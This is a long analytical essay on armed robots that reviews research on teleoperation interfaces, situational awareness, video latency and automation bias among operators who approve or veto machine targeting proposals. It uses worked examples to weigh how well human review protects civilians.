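Another common argument against autonomous weapons is that governments may go to war more readily if robots do the fighting and fewer of their soldiers die. Lin and colleagues include this among the risks, and Cummings mentions that such weapons might make leaders less inclined towards diplomacy.

Robots make a war politically easier by keeping soldiers away from it, and a remotely controlled robot does this as well as an autonomous one. The worry about easier wars is therefore reasonable, but it has little to do with who decides to fire. iRobot presented this distance as an advantage when Dyer wrote that the American public's falling tolerance for casualties was helping to drive demand for smart weapons and for machines that let soldiers be present at a distance. The operator's safety allows her to shoot second, but it might also make her government quicker to send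 the robot. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on this ground should also object to SWORDS and cruise missiles.

Autonomy could add to the temptation to go to war by removing a limit on how many robots an army can use. An army that needs one trained operator for each robot can send only as many robots as it has operators. If one person can supervise twenty robots, or none is needed, the army can fight a larger war without putting more of its people at risk. Requiring a person to approve every shot would slow that growth somewhat, because each approval takes some of a person's attention. It would not reduce a government's temptation to start a small war with the operators it already has.

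## Experiments on remote-control interfaces and situational awareness

An operator who can wait before firing benefits only if she learns more in the meantime. Researchers call the knowledge she needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the robot, understanding its significance and anticipating what will happen next. They have studied it largely with rescue robots, whose operators also cannot see the robot's surroundings directly.

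Operators spend much of their time gaining situational awareness. Drury, Keyes and Yanco, in *LASSOing HRI*, cite earlier observations of operators on timed searches for disaster victims, who on average spent 30 percent of their time solely on working out where the robot was and what was happening around it. Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017), in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, cite a figure as high as 49 percent.

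Joseph Dyer hoped that self-driving robots would free operators for their real work, but Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, estimated that better driving software would shorten a mission by at most 25 percent unless it came with better support for situational awareness (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007, *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*).

### How researchers measure awareness

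Mica Endsley, the engineer whose 1988 definition of situational awareness is still the usual one, divided it into three levels. An operator watching a figure in a doorway reaches the first level, perception, when she notices that he is holding something long. The second is comprehension, when she understands that the object is a broom and that he has come out to see what is making the noise. The third is projection, when she can tell that he is about to step back inside. A sharper picture helps mostly with perception, and inquiries into mistaken killings describe people who had good video and misread it.

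The most direct way to measure all three levels is to stop the task and question the operator. In Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the screen and asks questions with known answers, such as how many people are in the room, whether the nearest one is facing the robot, and whether the robot will clear the door frame on its present course. *Immersive telepresence on the operation of unmanned vehicles* used this technique to compare an ordinary control station with an immersive view of an unmanned vehicle's surroundings. Operators with the immersive view had better awareness and drove better when the task required them to look closely at the surroundings.

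Freezing a run to test the operator's awareness works best in a simulation, and it takes time. Parasuraman and colleagues decided against it because their runs lasted only three minutes. They relied partly on operators' ratings of their own awareness, citing research in which such ratings did as well as objective tests. But operators who fail to notice something, such as a person behind a door, will not lower their ratings for missing it.

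Drury and colleagues asked operators to think aloud, then sorted what they said. "I've been here before" counts as good awareness of location if the operator is right. Other experimenters count collisions and missed objects. Those counts are objective, but they measure awareness indirectly, because an operator can avoid collisions by driving slowly.

### What a remote view takes away

Many robots send their operators only video, and Nielsen and colleagues repeat a common complaint that this is like looking at the world through a "soda straw". People can see nearly 200 degrees from side to side, while the camera on the simulated robot in de Barros and Lindeman's *Performance Effects of Multi-sensory Displays in Virtual Teleoperation Environments* covered 60 degrees. At a distance of one metre, a camera like that shows an area about 1.2 metres wide, so the robot can be almost touching someone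 its operator can't see.

The picture also shows little fine detail. Suppose the 60-degree picture is 640 dots wide, as in standard-definition video. At ten metres it covers a width of 11.5 metres, so each dot covers nearly 2 centimetres, and a broom handle or a rifle barrel is only one or two dots thick. If the operator zooms in to a 10-degree view, the handle becomes about nine dots thick, but she sees only a strip 1.75 metres wide and loses sight of whoever is standing beside the man. A high-definition camera triples the number of dots across the picture, which eases this trade-off but does not remove it. At least one working bomb squad has tried wide-angle cameras on its robot.

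Single-lens video also removes the depth perception that comes from having two eyes. Tyczka, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation*, wrote that nearly all bomb-disposal robots then in use had single-lens cameras. Their operators judged distance from shadows and similar clues, or reached out with the robot's arm until it touched the object, which could set off a bomb.

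In *Remote Auditory Target Detection Using an Unmanned Vehicle* (2012), Jansen, van Breda and Elliott write that most robots carry no microphones, which they find surprising. Soldiers on foot hear a car before it comes round the corner, a person moving in the next room or someone loading a gun, and turn towards the sound almost by instinct. An operator watching silent video gets none of these warnings.

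The operator can't feel what the robot touches or how it is leaning. When the robot tips sideways on rubble, a camera fixed to its body tips with it, while the operator's chair stays level. In a bare passage or in smoke, the picture may contain no upright edge to reveal the tilt. Few of the experiments deal with this problem. Nielsen and colleagues, for instance, tested their interface only on flat floors.

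### Maps, video and eight rescuers

Designers can give the operator a map to try to replace some of what is missing. Many robots can build one as they move by measuring the distance to the walls with a laser. Designers then have to decide whether the map or the video should dominate the screen.

Drury, of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, and her colleagues tested the two options on eight people aged 25 to 60 with search-and-rescue experience. Each drove two similar robots through an indoor test course that the US standards institute had built for rescue robots. They had 25 minutes with each robot to find as many victims as they could. They then had five minutes to drive back to a place they had already seen, which nobody had told them to remember.

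The map-centred screen showed the walls as blue three-dimensional blocks around a red model of the robot. A video panel swung left or right as the camera turned. The video-centred screen had a large picture from the front camera and a small one from the rear camera, like a car's rear-view mirror. Coloured bars under the main picture warned of nearby obstacles, and the map was at the edge.

Two researchers classified 100 remarks from the runs with the map-centred screen and 92 from the runs with the video-centred screen. Operators knew more about what the robot was doing when they had the large video picture, with 14 remarks showing good awareness of its activity, against 6 with the map. They could tell more easily that the robot was stuck because they saw the scene stop moving past. The video also seemed to help them notice obstacles, with 27 correct remarks against 12.

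The paper concludes that maps give operators better awareness of the robot's location and condition, and that video gives them better awareness of its surroundings and activity. But only the difference for activity was statistically significant, and with five kinds of awareness compared, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten. Some of the percentages also come from very small counts. Operators were "172% more" likely to reveal poor awareness of activity with the map, but this figure compares three remarks with one. The video-centred robot also had lights and a second camera, so the screen layout may not explain its advantage.

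Although the operators were experienced rescuers, when they used the map-centred screen 21 of their remarks showed ignorance of nearby obstacles and 12 showed knowledge of them. One man complained that the blue blocks hid what he wanted to see. Several operators could not understand why the robot would not move, because they had forgotten that it was in a mode that stopped it near obstacles. Another, busy with the driving, said he had "sort of lost focus on what I'm supposed to be doing", which was to find victims. This is the problem Dyer described, and it supports his wish to automate the driving, but the confusion about the stopping mode came from a very simple piece of automation.

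### Putting map and video into one view

Nielsen and colleagues thought that operators struggled because they had to combine separate information in their heads. The usual screen shows the video in one window and the map in another. To tell whether an object in the video is the obstacle on the map, the operator has to work out which way the robot is facing, then which way the camera is facing, and mentally rotate one picture to match the other.

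The interface combined the robot's map and live video in one view for the operator. It drew the map as a three-dimensional scene, with a scale model of the robot at its correct position, seen from just above and behind. The video appeared on a panel in front of the model and moved around it as the camera turned, so that an object in the video appeared in roughly the same direction as the matching block on the map. The researchers compared this view with an ordinary two-window screen in a series of experiments.

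| Task | People | Separate windows | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated robot | 32 | 249 seconds | 212 seconds, with 87% fewer collisions |
| Follow a set route, real robot over 700 metres away | 8 | 553 seconds | 270 seconds, with 93% fewer collisions |
| Explore a simulated room | 60, half on each screen | 17 of 30 could not finish | 9 of 30 could not finish |
| Look for flags in a simulated maze, with a movable camera | 88, half on each screen | 250 seconds, 6.0 collisions | 157 seconds, 0.6 collisions |
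| Search a simulated cave for six minutes | 18 | 18.1 places identified | 21.1 places identified |
| Search a real university building | The same 18 | 44.5 seconds to identify each object | 40.0 seconds to identify each object |

These effects on driving are large, and they appear with a real robot as well as in simulations. In the flag search, people with separate windows spent some of their extra time stopping at every junction, turning the camera to look down the side passage and centring it again. People with the combined view could usually keep moving because they could see which way the camera was pointing relative to the robot.

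The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new interface, because its inventors also built the ordinary screen that it beat. The new interface also has much the same design as the map-centred screen whose blocks got in the way of Drury's rescuers. A combined view helps people steer, but it can hide part of the video, which is what an operator most needs when deciding what a man is holding.

The searches are closer to the job of an armed robot. In the simulated cave, operators had to tell whether each cell contained a person and, if so, what colour the person's clothes were. The combined view helped a little. In the real building, operators looked for objects hidden in piles of cardboard and foam, and the combined view made no significant difference to how many they found. They identified each object 10 percent faster with it, but this doesn't show that they judged any better. Nielsen and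 colleagues suggested that the searches improved at all because searching involves a lot of driving.

### Knowing where the radio will fail

Situational awareness includes knowing the robot's state, and for a remote operator the most important part of that is often the radio link. The operator can lose control by driving the robot a few metres too far round a corner. A phone-style signal bar shows that the link is weakening, but not which way to drive to improve it.

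Parasuraman and colleagues put four directional antennas on the corners of a small robot. Their software compared the signal at the front with that at the back, and the left with the right, to estimate which direction would improve reception. It then coloured the border of the video green on that side and red on the opposite side. In trial drives, the estimate correctly predicted 78 percent of the time whether the signal would rise or fall.

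They tested the border on university students and staff, most of whom had little experience with robots. Technical faults spoiled four runs, leaving results from twenty people, ten with the coloured border and ten with an ordinary signal bar. Each had three minutes to find symbols on the walls of a maze, and the run ended early if the robot lost contact. People with the border found 4.5 symbols on average, compared with 2.6 for those with the signal bar. Four people with the border lost contact, compared with six with the bar.

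The number of symbols found is the more convincing result, because the difference in lost connections depends on two people. However, the group with the border found more symbols partly because it had longer to search. Its runs lasted 168 seconds on average, compared with 121 for the group without the border, so the two groups found about 1.6 and 1.3 symbols a minute. At its own rate, the group without the border would have found about one more symbol in 168 seconds, which is roughly half of the difference between the groups.

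This kind of aid would be valuable to the operator of an armed robot that cannot fire without her approval. But the maze had one fixed transmitter, and nobody was interfering with its signal. If an enemy switches a jammer on and off, a direction marked green a minute ago may lead the robot out of contact.

### Adding touch and sound

Operators' eyes are already busy, so some designers have tried conveying information through other senses. De Barros and Lindeman gave eighteen university students a belt with eight small motors. When a simulated robot came within 1.25 metres of an object, the motor on that side vibrated, and it vibrated harder as the robot got closer. The students searched three cluttered virtual rooms for red spheres. In one search, they had only the belt. In another, they also heard a bump for each collision and an engine note that rose with speed. In the remaining search,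 they had the belt and sounds, plus a speedometer and a ring of on-screen dots that repeated the belt's warnings.

The students had an average of 17.1 collisions with the belt alone, 12.8 with sound and 14.7 with everything. These differences were not statistically significant until the researchers divided each student's collisions by the distance driven and adjusted for differences between students. The bump sound helped even though it came only after the robot had hit something. De Barros and Lindeman thought that a few audible bumps taught people how far away a wall was when it looked close on the screen.

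The extra dots and speedometer brought no further improvement, and some students found them distracting. The students also tended to ignore the belt, which vibrated near a wall even when they did not intend to drive into it. Operators of armed robots can likewise learn to ignore a warning that comes too often.

None of the interfaces helped the students find more spheres. Each room had twelve red spheres, each half a metre across, and the students found about eight with each interface, a high rate of misses for objects that large. Some students probably stopped too soon, because they did not know how many spheres there were and had been told to hurry.

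Jansen and colleagues, from the Dutch research institute TNO and the US Army, found a larger benefit from sound in a test at Fort Benning, Georgia, in June 2010. They placed mock explosives that made sounds in two rooms, including a grenade near the ceiling, a mine on a high shelf and plastic explosive with a timer on a chair. Operators in a tent outside wore headsets and drove a robot in to find and identify each object. The published figures are consistent with sixteen operators each doing the task eighteen times.

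In one arrangement, the operator turned the robot's cameras and microphone with a joystick. In another, the cameras and microphone copied the movements of the operator's head. The "telepresence" arrangement added a separate picture for each eye and microphones on either side of the cameras, so the operator could hear where a sound came from.

| Arrangement | Correct identifications | Average time |
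|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 61.5% | About 113 seconds |
| Head movements | 64.6% | About 89 seconds |
| Telepresence | 87.5% | 65 seconds |

Turning the cameras with the head made people faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improved only when they also had directional sound and binocular vision. The researchers credited the sound, which is plausible because the task was to find a noisy object, but the test added both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The joystick users also wore headsets and had to keep their heads still, which is more awkward than looking at a screen and may have slowed them.

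Unusually, this test measured whether people identified things correctly as well as how smoothly they drove. Better equipment reduced identification errors from about four in ten to one in eight, which is encouraging. However, the rooms were silent apart from the target, and an operator who relies on hearing would lose much of this advantage next to a running engine or during a gunfight. One error in eight is also still a lot if the next step is to fire.

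### A quarter of a second

All of this sensory information reaches the operator late. Robert Testa, the Army engineer, told Mobility Engineering that video delay should be at most 250 milliseconds, but this was a target for his engineers rather than a binding Army limit.

The distance something moves before the operator sees it is its speed multiplied by the delay. A person walking at about 1.5 metres a second moves 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 metres during Testa's maximum delay of 0.25 seconds.

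| Delay | Person walking (1.5 m/s) | Person running (4 m/s) | Robot at 5 miles an hour | Rounds fired at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 0.38 metres | 1 metre | 0.6 metres | 2 or 3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.75 metres | 2 metres | 1.1 metres | 5 |
| 1 second | 1.5 metres | 4 metres | 2.2 metres | 10 |

If the gun is still and the operator fires when a walking man reaches the aiming mark on her screen, a quarter-second video delay is enough for the bullet to pass behind him, because his chest is less than half a metre wide. With a one-second delay, the bullet may hit the person following him. The time she takes to press the trigger and the time her command takes to reach the gun add to the error.

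She can do better by swinging the gun to keep the mark on him. The gun and the man then both keep moving during the delay, which cancels most of the error. But this works only while he keeps the same pace. If he stops, turns or drops to the floor, the gun swings on past him until the new picture arrives and she reacts to it.

A person may also drop to the floor or stop suddenly because he is giving up. Suppose a man lets go of a rifle and raises his hands while the operator is firing, and she needs one second to recognise what he is doing and release the trigger. If the link adds a quarter-second delay, she stops after 1.25 seconds, and the link accounts for a fifth of that time. If it adds a one-second delay, she stops after two seconds, and the link accounts for half. So once an army has met Testa's target, it would save more lives by making a surrender easier to recognise than by cutting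 another 50 milliseconds from the video delay, but if the delay is a second or more, it needs to fix the link first.

Delay does much less harm to an operator who has not yet fired. A man who surrenders normally keeps his hands up for longer than a second, and she will see them if she waits. Colin Angle's "shoot second" argument therefore holds only if the operator knows how long the delay is and is willing to wait at least that long, plus the time she needs to understand the picture.

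Nielsen and colleagues had eighteen volunteers drive a simulated robot through mazes with delays of zero, half a second and one second. At those delays, volunteers finished 27, 26 and 19 percent faster with the combined view than with separate windows, and had 84, 65 and 27 percent fewer collisions. With the combined view and a half-second delay, they took about as long as with separate windows and no delay. A good display can therefore make up for some delay, though its advantage in avoiding collisions shrinks as the delay grows.

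Software sometimes copes with delay worse than people do. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated runs in which a program steered a vehicle along a lane using delayed video. The program reliably kept the vehicle in its lane when the delay was under 150 milliseconds, but usually failed when it was over 225. Extra delay in the commands made it fail sooner. Both figures are below Testa's 250 milliseconds, but they do not transfer directly to a slow robot with a human driver, who can anticipate a bend or stop and wait. Even so, the results suggest that a small increase in delay can cause a large drop in performance.

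### Headsets, predicted pictures and shared control

Research on interfaces has since moved towards headsets that immerse the operator in the scene. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) cites reviews that describe this shift and the hope that it will help operators understand the space around the robot better and find the controls more natural.

Remote-control hardware has become cheap. *Low-Cost Teleoperation Extension for Mobile Manipulators* (2026) tested thirty people, aged 24 to 35, on a mobile robot with two arms. They did three handling tasks using a keyboard, a commercial virtual-reality headset, and a smartphone worn as a headset. With both headsets, they drove the robot with pedals. They did better with either headset than with the keyboard on every task. However, a keyboard is a poor way to control two arms, and the pedals may have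 helped as much as the view did. Military robots have mostly used joysticks and game controllers, which would have made a harder comparison.

Nausea used to be a serious objection to headsets. In *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026), 95 percent of participants reported no nausea, dizziness or fatigue after driving a mobile robot. The designers had separated the movement of the displayed picture from that of the robot's camera. Participants also agreed strongly that vibrating hand controllers helped them avoid collisions, and unlike the students with the belt, they did not find the vibrations distracting. These are self-reports from a short experiment, and an armed robot's operator may have to wear a headset for hours.

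Other researchers try to hide the delay with a "predictive display", which shows the operator an estimate of what the camera sees now instead of what it saw a moment ago. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) describes how early versions used the known movements of the robot and its camera to calculate how the scene should look. Newer versions use AI models that generate the missing video frames.

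Such methods can work well when the scene is still. *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) compared remote-controlled ultrasound scans with and without a preview image, with fifteen people performing five scans each. With the preview image, their effort and the time they took did not differ significantly between no delay and a half-second delay. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) also adjusts the correction to each user's way of moving.

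Unlike a patient lying still for a scan, a person in front of an armed robot may move unpredictably. Software can calculate how a wall will shift on the screen because the robot's own movement causes the shift, but it has no such basis for predicting that a man is about to drop his rifle. A video model tends to continue the motion it has already seen, so if a man walking forward with a long object stops and raises his hands, the generated frames may still show him walking forward. Prediction is a reasonable aid for driving, but an operator should not fire based on a generated image. A designer could switch prediction off when the operator arms the gun, or show her the predicted walls with the real, slightly delayed image of the person.

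Another approach is shared control, in which the operator and the software each guide part of a movement. *SPIRIT* (2026) describes a system that shifts authority between the person and the robot and conveys the robot's uncertainty to the operator through touch and graphics laid over the real scene. Fifteen people rated statements such as "I felt capable of anticipating the robot's actions." This statement concerns projection, Endsley's third level, which most of the earlier experiments neglected. But the ratings record only how capable people felt, so they don't show whether people predicted the robot's actions correctly.

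### From a rescue course to a firefight

Most of these experiments are small. With ten people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 times the typical spread between individuals. Parasuraman and colleagues, for example, found no significant difference in collisions, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. The students, staff and science-museum visitors in several of the studies also had only minutes of practice, while military operators train for much longer. Training would probably reduce the advantage of an intuitive screen, because experienced operators have already learned to combine a map with video.

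Nobody in the experiments tried to defeat the operator. A disaster victim wants the robot to find him, but an enemy might hide, throw a blanket over the camera or pretend to surrender. The operator of an armed robot may be safe from the shooting, but other soldiers nearby may not be, and they may be shouting at her to fire. Under that pressure, she would lose some of the patience that remote control is supposed to allow.

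Rescue experiments also measure the wrong kind of error for armed robots. Researchers record how many victims or objects people failed to find, because a rescuer's worst error is to miss someone. A rescuer who mistakes a coat for a victim wastes a few minutes, but the operator of an armed robot can kill someone by misidentifying what is on the screen. An interface that makes operators quicker to notice figures could also make them quicker to mistake a broom for a rifle. To test this, researchers would have to show operators armed and unarmed people through different interfaces and count wrong decisions to fire separately from missed threats. The test with mock explosives at Fort Benning came closest, but its targets were all objects.

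## Experiments on people who approve or veto a machine's proposal

Once the software has labelled the man in the doorway "armed person", the operator has to notice if the label is wrong. If the software fails to detect a child behind him, the operator gets no prompt about the child.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a shot at a man with a broom, and errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

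When a shot needs the operator's approval, doing nothing protects the person targeted, but an operator who has only a veto must act before the countdown ends. Cummings wrote in Technology and Society that even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to see a problem and respond. Most of the delay in a real veto comes from working out whether there is a problem.

### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

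Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten test rounds.

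After most answers, the participant received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change her mind. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they decided at random whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The researchers estimated the rate at 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

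That may be so, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these rates combine good changes with bad ones. The participants also had little to lose by taking advice, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5.

Participants with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. The perfect scorers changed their answers more often when the advice came from a well-tested AI (about 20 percent of the time) than from one still in testing (16 percent). The weakest participants made little distinction between the two.

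In their next experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found a considerable difference between the public and military personnel at identifying aircraft. They had thought the public was a fair substitute for military personnel because they saw no reason for the two groups to differ at this task.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To test for automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture.

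The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice in 8.3 percent of the trials where it was wrong, and civilians in 18.2 percent.

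The paper suggests that military education and the academy's teaching about AI explain the gap. That is plausible but unproven, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The adjusted estimates account for this difference and for sex, age and attitudes to AI, but they cannot account for the three years between the two surveys, during which chatbots became widely used and their mistakes widely known.

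Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people dismiss good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion seems unjustified, because the study counted participants as rejecting correct advice whenever the AI was right and they kept their first answer. This would include participants whose first answer was already right and who kept it because the AI agreed with them.

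According to the paper, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, which should be about half of the trials with AI advice. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, gives about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include nearly all the trials with advice, and in many of the "rejections" the cadet's first answer probably already matched the AI's. The figures for following wrong advice are more reliable, because a cadet who changed an answer to match the AI must have disagreed with it at first.

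### What a human check adds

Suppose software monitors 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are combatants, and classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It flags 95 combatants, but also 5 percent of the 9,900 civilians, which is 495 people. Fewer than one in six of the people it flags are combatants, because civilians far outnumber combatants in the town.

Now add a reviewer who passes every real combatant and rejects some of the false alarms.

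| Reviewer | Civilians still approved as targets | Civilians as a share of all approved targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 84% |
| Catches 20% of false alarms | 396 | 81% |
| Catches 80% of false alarms | 99 | 51% |

With either reviewer, the army could truthfully say that a person had approved every target, but one reviewer removes 99 civilians from the list and the other removes 396. Even the better reviewer approves slightly more civilians than combatants, so an army that found these numbers in a test should not use the system to choose targets.

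The reviewer's check helps only to the extent that her judgement is independent of the software's. If the software mistakes a broom for a rifle because the picture is dim, she may do the same, because she sees the same picture. The 495 false alarms are also likely to be harder than average, because the software has already cleared the 9,405 easier cases. A reviewer who recognises 80 percent of civilians in a general test may therefore do worse on these. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 80 percent would cut the 99 remaining civilians to about 20, but only if her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If both make the same mistakes, all 99 stay on the list.

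The West Point results give a very rough idea of how trained people might do. Cadets misidentified 23 percent of the aircraft in practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden. If they did no worse in the timed rounds, and wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer another 8 percent of the time, they finished with the wrong answer in about 31 percent of trials in which the AI was wrong. Reviewers with that error rate would leave about 150 civilians on the list. The number means little because the cadets were identifying aircraft rather than people, but most of those errors would be the reviewer's own mistakes that happened to match the software's, so eliminating automation bias would not remove them.

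More accurate software helps less if it makes the reviewer less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut the false alarms in the example from 5 percent of civilians to 1 percent, so that the software flags 99 civilians instead of 495. If the reviewer comes to trust the software and catches only 20 percent of these errors instead of 80 percent, 79 civilians remain on the final list, only 20 fewer than before.

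### How many robots one person can run

A reviewer also needs time to examine a proposal, and Dyer expected operators to move from driving one robot to supervising several. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) starts from the standard estimate of how many robots one person can run: the time a robot can be left alone, divided by the time it then needs from the operator, plus one.

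If each robot can run alone for 30 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the estimate is 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4 robots. While the first robot runs, the operator can help the three others for 10 seconds each, then return to the first when its 30 seconds are up.

However, she never gets a rest. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With these numbers, two robots keep the operator busy 50 percent of the time and three keep her busy 75 percent, so even three is slightly too many.

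The estimate also assumes that no robot waits for the operator. A robot may wait because she is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add this wait to the time each robot needs, which makes the formula 30 ÷ (10 + waiting time) + 1. An average wait of 5 seconds reduces the estimate from four robots to three, and a wait of 20 seconds reduces it to two.

Decisions to fire can easily keep other robots waiting. An operator can quickly tell one robot to go round a fallen chair, but she ought to study the image of a figure in a doorway until she understands it before deciding whether another robot may shoot.

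When several robots propose shots at once, requiring an operator's approval delays some shots, while giving her only a veto can let some through unchecked. Suppose that four robots propose shots at the same moment and she needs 10 seconds for each decision. If the robots need her approval, the fourth waits 30 seconds before she turns to it and cannot fire in the meantime. If they fire after a 30-second countdown unless she vetoes the shot, the fourth fires just as she turns to it. With the same countdown and 20 seconds per decision, she finishes only one decision before the other three robots fire.

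### Four drones and a thirty-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto like this on twelve people, nine of whom were serving officers or in officer training. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated armed drones attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with thirteen.

Three people used a table of times and targets, and three others had the same information as a coloured timeline. For another three, the computer also pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. The last three had the timeline and drones that armed and fired by themselves when the conditions for an attack were met, unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

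The longest waits occurred when operators did not notice that a drone needed them. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. Typically, the operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or failed to redirect a drone that was flying into a danger area. These lapses in awareness accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

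When the researchers included waiting times in the formula, their estimates of how many drones one person could control in the harder session fell by 36 to 67 percent. The veto system had the smallest drop. Automating the firing removed some of the operators' work, but they still lost track of what was happening.

The computer's recommendations did harm in the harder session. People who received them focused on perfecting the schedule, even though fixing one conflict sometimes created another, and lost track of the drones. Even accurate advice could mislead them by drawing their attention to the wrong task. A gun mount that draws boxes around figures could similarly keep the operator watching a man in a doorway while someone else comes down the stairs.

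Only three people used each display, so these comparisons are weak, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from them. They measured waiting times and don't report whether anyone vetoed a mistaken shot. Their results suggest that a supervisor may be looking elsewhere when a countdown begins, but give little evidence of how well she judges once she looks.

Later work suggests that even corrected estimates should be treated with caution. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that the older formulas are too optimistic, partly because their terms do not separate the robot's abilities from the person's behavior. For instance, how long a robot "can be left alone" may depend on how nervous its operator is.

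### Training, warnings, reasons and time

The West Point results are encouraging about training as a remedy for automation bias. However, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even in users as highly trained as pilots. It recommends requiring users to meet standards for understanding a system before they operate it.

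It is also unclear what the training should contain. In the nine-country survey, people who were better at identifying aircraft deferred less. In the West Point comparison, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for whether participants were cadets or civilians. Neither experiment tested training directly by comparing a trained group with a similar untrained one.

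Another idea is to tell the operator how far to trust the machine. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the matched civilians, whose rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets judged well how far to trust the adviser.

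In the experiment, though, both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the label the cadets responded to was unrelated to accuracy. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible in general, but it makes the operator depend on whoever did the testing. She also can't tell from a general label whether the software is wrong about the figure in front of her. An accurate percentage beside the box might help her judge that, but neither aircraft experiment tried this.

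Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that explaining a machine's answer can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or too demanding to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the best designs make people question the answer and verify it themselves. A caption reading "rifle detected" might persuade the operator without giving her anything to check.

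It may be better to make the operator give reasons. A control unit could keep the gun locked until she had entered what the man was holding and what he was doing with it. Nobody in the aircraft experiments had to give reasons, so those experiments don't show whether this works. It would also take time. If it added 5 seconds to the 10 that each robot needs, the standard estimate would fall from four robots to three.

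In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, so they had a judgement of their own to compare with it. The researchers were not testing this safeguard. An operator whose screen already shows a box marked "armed person" has not formed her own judgement first, and may defer more readily than the cadets did. A simple remedy to test would be to show her the figure for a few seconds before the label appears, though this would lose some of the speed that armies want from the software.

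Some evidence suggests that hurrying people makes them rely more on advice. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time. Those rounds also hid one of the aircraft's identifying features completely, so the shorter time may not be the cause. A minimum viewing time before the gun unlocks would stop the operator from approving a shot by reflex, but it wouldn't ensure that she uses the time to look.

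Redesigning the screen can make operators feel better informed. In *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, Shankar, Jin and colleagues had 24 people each command a team of robots in a game of capture the flag. Grouping the commands by purpose and hiding rarely used settings raised players' average rating of their own awareness from 3.2 to 5.1 out of 7. The average was 5.3 for a version that also showed each robot's fuel and task on its symbol. But everyone had learned the game on the old screen, which gave the new ones an advantage, and the researchers did not record game scores. Feeling well informed could also make an operator less inclined to check the machine's proposals.

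### From pictures of aircraft to people

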